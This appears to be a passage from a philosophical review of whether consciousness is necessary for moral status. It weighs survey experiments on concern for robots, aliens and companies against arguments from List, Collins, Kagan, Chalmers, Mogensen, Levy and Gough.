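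Participants might add feelings that the story rules out. Someone who reads that a machine watches the sky may imagine it enjoying the sunset, which is why the second machine looks at instruments. Researchers should still ask participants how much each machine can enjoy or mind things. If participants attribute more enjoyment to the machine with visual experiences than to the one without, that could explain any extra concern for it. The unfelt emotions would be even harder to convey, since many people may not understand how something could be afraid without feeling afraid.

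A small study would also unfairly favour the affective stance, which predicts no difference between the first two machines, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Suppose researchers want to rule out a difference of 0.3 points or more on a seven-point scale, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. If there is truly no difference, they would need about 430 people per version to have an 80% chance of ruling out one that large.

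## Do these judgements tell us what has moral status?

These judgements give some support to the view that consciousness matters morally, but little to the view that nothing else does. Surveys can't settle whether a being has moral status, since most people could be wrong. But philosophers often argue about moral status by appealing to judgements they expect their readers to share, so it matters where those judgements come from.

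### The argument from common judgement

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People judge it worse to destroy an agent that they take to be conscious.
2. Widely shared moral judgements are evidence of what matters morally.
3. Therefore, consciousness probably matters to moral status.

The experiments support the first premise fairly well for agents that people think can suffer or enjoy things. They hardly support it for agents with only neutral experiences, and if Wyrwa's affective stance is right, the premise is false for those agents. So far, the argument therefore favours the view that feelings matter, rather than consciousness in general.

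*Zombies Incorporated* defends the second premise. It follows the philosopher G. E. Moore, who thought that common-sense beliefs are more likely to be true than extravagant philosophical theories that contradict them. Something is more likely to be there if many people report seeing it, and a moral intuition may likewise be more likely to be correct if many people share it. But agreement adds little evidence if everyone shares the same source of error, as when a thousand people look through the same pink window and agree that the snow is pink.

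Empathy with familiar bodies could be such a source of error. Some people gave up a life to save red-blooded aliens even after reading that all the aliens had the same experiences. Hardly anyone would conclude that red blood gives a being moral status. A sceptic can say that concern for a wincing robot is no better justified, because its face and voice trigger empathy whether or not the robot is suffering.

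This charge has some support, since people thought it more wrong to harm artificial beings with human-like bodies. But it can't explain all the results. Some experiments changed only a written description of what an agent could feel or perceive, and adults thought that a push hardly hurt a humanoid robot. Empathy also isn't always a source of error. If suffering is bad, people may come to notice this because it distresses them. Empathy misleads people when they feel it for suffering that isn't there, as may have happened when they spared a chatbot that begged, though they doubted it could suffer.

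A lack of empathy can also mislead us. Kenneth Silver suggests that companies are so unlike us that we are badly placed to judge whether they are conscious, and may be biased against them. *Zombies Incorporated* replies that rocks are very unlike us too, yet nobody thinks it is biased to deny that they have experiences. But a rock, unlike a company, doesn't make plans or answer letters, so we have better reasons to deny that a rock has a mind than to deny that a company does.

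Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that consciousness is necessary for moral status. If shared judgements are evidence, and Sytsma and Machery's two-source hypothesis is right, there is similar evidence that intelligence matters too.

### Are group agents conscious?

People who care less about companies because they think companies can't feel may be right to do so, but only if that belief is true. List (2015) argues in *What is it like to be a group agent?* that companies have little or no phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is little or nothing it is like to be one. He accepts that groups can be aware of things in a functional sense. The FBI, for example, can hold information about a suspect, attend to it and report it.

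List's argument relies on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed. In this theory, a system is more conscious the more its parts depend on one another in processing information. To calculate the theory's measure, Φ (phi), one imagines dividing the system into two parts, A and B. One then randomises the state of A, works out how unpredictable this makes the next state of B, and repeats the process with A and B swapped. Φ is the sum of the two results for the division at which the parts depend on each other least, allowing for their sizes.

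For example, if two switches each reverse their own position every second, randomising one doesn't affect the other, so Φ is 0. If each switch instead copies the other, randomising either one makes the other's next position a coin toss. That is one bit of uncertainty in each direction, so Φ is 2.

List thinks that a typical company would have a much lower Φ than a mouse's brain. A company's departments depend more on their own staff than on one another. Even its board would keep working fairly well if some members started behaving randomly, because the others would adapt. And most of the information processing in a company happens inside people's heads, not between them. The theory also holds that when one system contains another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. Since a human brain presumably has a higher Φ than any company, no company would be conscious under this rule.

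The theory has some evidence in its favour, since it can explain why the cerebellum doesn't seem to produce consciousness despite having more neurons than the cerebral cortex. The cerebellum's parts are less integrated. But the theory remains controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a possible system that has a very high Φ but does only mechanical number-crunching. List replies that his own argument requires a high Φ only to be necessary for consciousness, not sufficient.

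Companies are more likely to count as conscious under other theories. Global workspace theory, in which consciousness depends on making information available throughout a system, would in principle allow a group to be conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism (the view that everything is physical) is true, the United States is probably conscious. List thinks Schwitzgebel relies on a looser idea of integration than Φ, but this settles the matter only for people who accept Φ as the right measure.

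In their 2011 book, List and Philip Pettit said that companies should be responsible for what they do but should not have the same rights as people. Critics asked how they could justify this when they defined agency the same way for both. List answers that only an agent capable of phenomenal consciousness can matter in its own right. A company can still have rights, such as the right to make contracts, but only because these rights serve individuals. If unlimited corporate spending on elections doesn't serve individuals, companies have no right to it.

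List suggests this principle more than he argues for it. If someone defends it by pointing out that most people care less about companies than about individuals, they can't also use the principle as independent support for that judgement.

### Groups that feel through their members

Most philosophers who write about group agents think a group can be a moral agent and deserve blame, but can't be a moral patient. Collins argues in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights* that the best reasons for blaming groups are also reasons to think they have some rights of their own.

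Collins argues that a sophisticated machine can face a morally important choice, judge the options and control which one it takes, but isn't blameworthy because it can't suffer or feel remorse. So if a group deserves blame, it must be able to feel something, and she thinks it does so through its members. A member's feeling belongs to the group if the member has it within and because of their role, while performing that role and adopting the group's point of view.

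Suppose a university falls in the international rankings. A lecturer who privately doesn't care about rankings may still feel humiliated as a member of staff, because that is the expected response in the university's culture. Collins thinks this humiliation belongs to the university, as does any right not to be shamed that comes with it. Hunger doesn't usually belong to a group in this way, because few jobs require anyone to be hungry.

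One might object that only the lecturer has the feeling, so giving the university a right as well would count it twice. Collins agrees that only the lecturer feels it, but she says that humiliation also involves attitudes, such as caring about the rankings, and that here those attitudes are the university's. The lecturer as a private individual doesn't have the whole emotion, so the right isn't hers. This is hard to accept, since humiliation is bad largely because of how it feels, and only the lecturer feels it.

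Ordinary judgements also fit badly with Collins's starting point. Rai and Diermeier's participants were angry at companies that did wrong, so people seem willing to blame something without believing it feels much. She can say these people are mistaken, but then she can't rely heavily on the common judgement that machines aren't blameworthy.

Even if she is correct, a right not to be humiliated does not include a right to continue existing. A university could close without humiliating anyone, and afterwards nobody would be left to feel anything on its behalf.

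### Reasoning from what we owe companies

A philosopher might work out what companies are and then ask what we owe them. *Zombies Incorporated* does the reverse:

1. If something is a standard agent, we owe it an important kind of moral concern.
2. We don't owe companies that kind of concern.
3. Therefore, companies are not standard agents.

A standard agent is one with the same kind of psychology and mental states as a human. The concern we owe it includes respecting its autonomy, giving weight to its welfare and not punishing it too harshly. The examples of the coal company and the wage dispute support the second premise, and so does one from politics. If companies could join political parties as freely as people do, a party could use them to inflate its membership.

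The paper argues that, since companies can have goals and even procedures that work like emotions or moral reasoning, only a lack of experiences can explain why we owe them less. It allows that a company such as IKEA might still be "notable" in the way that a pyramid is, which means that we should take some account of it but may let our own interests decide how. The company isn't "respectable", which would mean that its status limits what we may do to it.

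But the examples don't clearly show that experience makes the difference. Companies that inflate a party's membership are a problem because they give too much power to whoever controls the companies. That would still be true if the companies were conscious, and we would object in the same way to a person who could make thousands of copies of himself before an election. And when a company shuts down, its members survive. So someone can agree that we owe companies less than people and still reject the paper's explanation.

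### Robots that plan but don't feel

Because companies differ from people in many ways, philosophers also use imaginary agents to isolate consciousness. In 2019, Shelly Kagan described a planet of metal robots that evolved naturally. They have families, literature, politics and plans for their lives, but scientists have correctly established that they feel nothing. A visiting scientist captures a small robot and is about to dissect it when its mother begs for its life.

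Kagan has no doubt that killing the child would be wrong, because the robots are agents with ambitions for their future. Uriah Kriegel thinks that only a seriously confused person would believe that rearranging metal plates harms anyone. *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (Shepherd, 2024) reports Kriegel's complaint that the story relies on words such as "desperately" and "angry", and on readers automatically assuming that the robots have the feelings that usually go with such behaviour.

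The begging chatbot gives this complaint some support. A reader of Kagan's story may likewise accept that the robots feel nothing but still imagine a frightened mother. Researchers could test this with a version in which the mother calmly explains why she objects.

But laypeople don't clearly agree with Kriegel. Autonomy raised their concern for AIs even when they had read that Corion, the imaginary office assistant, felt nothing. They don't clearly share Kagan's certainty either. In Huebner and Prinz's study, people leaned slightly towards accepting the erasure of an android that had feelings. The android had no mother to plead for it, which may have made its erasure easier to accept.

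### Vulcans and angels

David Chalmers imagines Vulcans, who are conscious and may want to advance science or raise a family, but have no emotions, pleasures or pains. He thinks killing a Vulcan would be monstrous. The philosopher David DeGrazia imagines similar beings, emotionless angels who do what is right simply because it is right. He concludes that the angels have nothing at stake, because they don't care emotionally whether they succeed.

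Shepherd finds both verdicts somewhat compelling and asks what could explain Chalmers's verdict. Consciousness alone doesn't seem to be enough. Few people would think a creature matters morally if all it ever experiences is a slight brightness. Giving it sharper vision, hearing and touch only adds neutral experiences. So if Vulcans matter, it is presumably because of something else, such as their goals.

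But a zombie would have goals too. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically or functionally identical to a human but has no experiences. One might reply that goals matter only if their owner consciously registers whether she achieves them. But a zombie can also register success and failure, just without experiencing it. Shepherd thinks the best reply is that consciousness puts a Vulcan in direct contact with things of value. Yet a zombie could know that kindness is valuable and try to be kind, and it isn't obvious why direct contact should matter more than knowledge.

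Shepherd therefore thinks that anyone who believes Vulcans matter is under pressure to accept that Kagan's robots matter too. One way to avoid this is to agree with DeGrazia about the angels. Another is to say that goals matter only when combined with consciousness. Shepherd thinks this is ad hoc, though it is less so if a goal matters only when it matters *to* someone. Anyone who takes this view would then have to explain why an unconscious agent can't be someone.

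None of the experiments described so far asked about killing a Vulcan. The aliens that could tell similar shades of red apart are perhaps the closest case, but unlike Vulcans, they had moods. Since people objected to lethal research on intelligent aliens in Sytsma and Machery's experiments, many would probably object to killing a Vulcan. But they might object for Kagan's reason, that she is an agent with plans, rather than Chalmers's, that she is conscious.

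### Autonomy without welfare

In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) develops the idea that agency can matter in its own right. He describes Artemis, who could be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, makes reasonably accurate judgements about what is worthwhile, and acts on them. She knows enough about the world to choose sensibly, and nobody has manipulated her into having her values. Mogensen thinks this is enough to make her autonomous, even though she has no emotions, moods, pleasures or pains.

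He argues that nothing can be good or bad *for* Artemis, because something that benefits a person can't leave her completely cold, and everything leaves Artemis cold. But we can still wrong her, because some of our duties to people don't depend on their welfare. For example, it is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's lentil stew, even if she would never notice and needs the protein, because she is entitled to live by her own convictions. If respect for autonomy doesn't depend on welfare, we should respect Artemis's autonomy too.

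In his other argument, Mogensen asks whether it would be permissible to kill any number of agents like Artemis to give a hamster a juicy huckleberry, and thinks it would not. He also points out that killing a person seems about equally wrong whether she is young or old, happy or depressed, although some people lose much more welfare than others when they are killed. We would expect this if killing is wrong mainly because it violates autonomy. The violation of autonomy could also explain why people object to painless killing.

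The hamster makes the case rather easy to judge. Someone could agree that Artemis matters more than a huckleberry but still think she matters far less than a human. To test this, an experiment would need to vary what people gain by killing her, much as Mazor and colleagues varied the number of aliens.

Myers and colleagues found extra condemnation for killing a human but not for torturing one, which fits Mogensen's account. A preference for humans could also explain this result, so a version of the study with Artemis, who isn't human, would be more informative.

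Mogensen leaves open whether an autonomous agent could lack consciousness altogether. Perhaps seeing snow in the garden justifies the belief that it has snowed partly because of what the experience is like. If so, a being without experiences might have no justified beliefs about the world, and so might not be rational enough to be autonomous. Kagan's robots would then fail Mogensen's test, while a conscious Vulcan could pass it.

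He also thinks it matters in practice whether an agent has welfare. We have more reason to give someone money for medicine than for her church, even if she cares more about the church. Similarly, we might have to let Artemis pursue her projects without having the same duty to help her as we would if her welfare were at stake.

### Doubts about the value of consciousness

In *Consciousness Ain't All That*, Levy (2024) doubts that experience matters as much as most philosophers think. He says his own experiences, apart from pain, seem rather faint, and he would not want anyone to conclude from this that killing him is less wrong.

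Some philosophers argue that conscious beings are inviolable because nobody else can have their experiences. Levy replies that the same privacy applies to access consciousness, in which information is available to the systems a being uses to reason, plan and speak. If he is thinking about giraffes, nobody else knows unless he tells them, whether or not the thought feels like anything. So privacy doesn't show that experience has special moral importance.

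Levy also points out that mice are almost certainly conscious. If consciousness alone made a being inviolable, it would be wrong to trap a few mice to protect grain that many people need. Richer experiences wouldn't explain why humans matter more, either. A mantis shrimp has between 12 and 16 kinds of light receptor, compared with our three, so for all we know its visual experiences are richer than ours.

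This is a good objection to basing moral status entirely on consciousness. It is weaker against the view that a being must be conscious to matter, but that its other capacities affect how much it matters. Many laypeople may hold a similar view, since they seem to give weight to both feeling and thinking.

Levy also questions whether intuitions about consciousness are reliable. Kriegel asks readers to imagine that God offers them astonishing success in return for all their future experiences. They would think and act as before but feel nothing. Kriegel thinks accepting would be no better for him than being destroyed and replaced with a duplicate. Levy suspects that Greeks of Homer's time, who are often said to have valued glory above life, would have taken the deal. If so, Kriegel's intuition may reflect the period he lives in more than any fact about consciousness.

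Levy admits that he isn't a classicist, but the same worry applies to the argument from common judgement. Jaeger and Bosten's survey of six countries makes it less likely that concern for feeling is limited to the West, but not that it is limited to our time. Levy thinks consciousness may be enough for moral status but may not be necessary. He suspects that dissecting Kagan's robot child would wrong it as much, or almost as much, as dissecting a human child would wrong the human child.

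### Does moral status help determine what is conscious?

Gough proposes that a being's moral status partly determines whether it is conscious, whereas most of these philosophers treat consciousness as something that might explain moral status. On this view, saying that there is something it is like to be a bat means that the bat is an appropriate object of a certain kind of empathy, in which we imagine its point of view and are morally moved by it. This empathy is appropriate partly because the bat has moral status. So everything conscious has moral status, but something can have moral status without being conscious. Gough gives the example of people in comas.

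Gough distinguishes two ways moral facts could play this role. A teapot is a teapot because of its shape, size and resistance to heat, but those are the criteria because of how people make tea. Moral facts might similarly set the criteria for consciousness, which a bat would then meet entirely because of its body and behaviour. He calls this anchoring. Alternatively, the bat's own moral status might be one of the facts that make it conscious, which he calls grounding. He doesn't choose between the two.

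Gough's main evidence is the scientific dispute over whether fish feel pain. Both sides agree that fish have a state that makes them avoid damage, responds to painkillers and changes their later behaviour. They disagree about whether this is enough to count as pain. Researchers have also asked whether fish will give something up to get a painkiller, although a painkiller would not protect them from injury. Gough thinks this question makes sense only because researchers are choosing criteria that matter morally.

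A simpler explanation is that pain is unpleasant, so researchers look for signs that fish find the state unpleasant. They may care about the answer for moral reasons, but that doesn't make the answer depend on morality. A doctor may look for a tumour because she cares about her patient, but her concern doesn't affect whether there is one.

To the objection that his proposal is counterintuitive, Gough replies that whether a state is a democracy also seems to depend only on its procedures, but is plausibly a partly moral question. Zombies seem to be a harder case. They are just like us except that they aren't conscious, so apparently only their lack of consciousness could make it inappropriate to empathise with them. Gough says that philosophers who stipulate that a zombie isn't conscious are in effect telling us not to empathise with it. We can follow that instruction in imagination, but that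 doesn't show that such a being is possible.

Another objection is that a being could passively see and hear but have no interests, and so be conscious without having moral status. Gough replies that if this being came to feel something bad, the feeling would matter directly, whereas a similar state in an unconscious system would not. This protects his claim only if the demands that the being might one day make on us count as a kind of moral status.

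The philosopher Peter Carruthers denies that consciousness has much to do with moral status. He thinks a mental state is conscious if the being also represents that state to itself, and that few animals can do this. He adds that we can sympathise with an animal's frustrated desires without imagining what it is like to have them. Gough replies that a digital thermometer that records its own readings would represent its own states, but nobody would call it conscious. Gough concludes that consciousness must require something more, and thinks moral status helps to determine what that is.

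If he is right, people aren't always biased when concern for a being leads them to attribute consciousness to it. Recognising that a being matters could be a legitimate step towards recognising that it has experiences. But the experiments don't show that people are recognising either of these things. People also see less mind in an animal once they know someone will eat it, even though its moral status hasn't changed.

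Gough's proposal would also make the argument from common judgement harder to use. We could not first establish that a robot is conscious and then infer that it matters, because we would need moral judgements to decide what counts as conscious. Likewise, even if List could measure a company's Φ exactly, he would already have made a moral judgement by choosing Φ as the test of consciousness.
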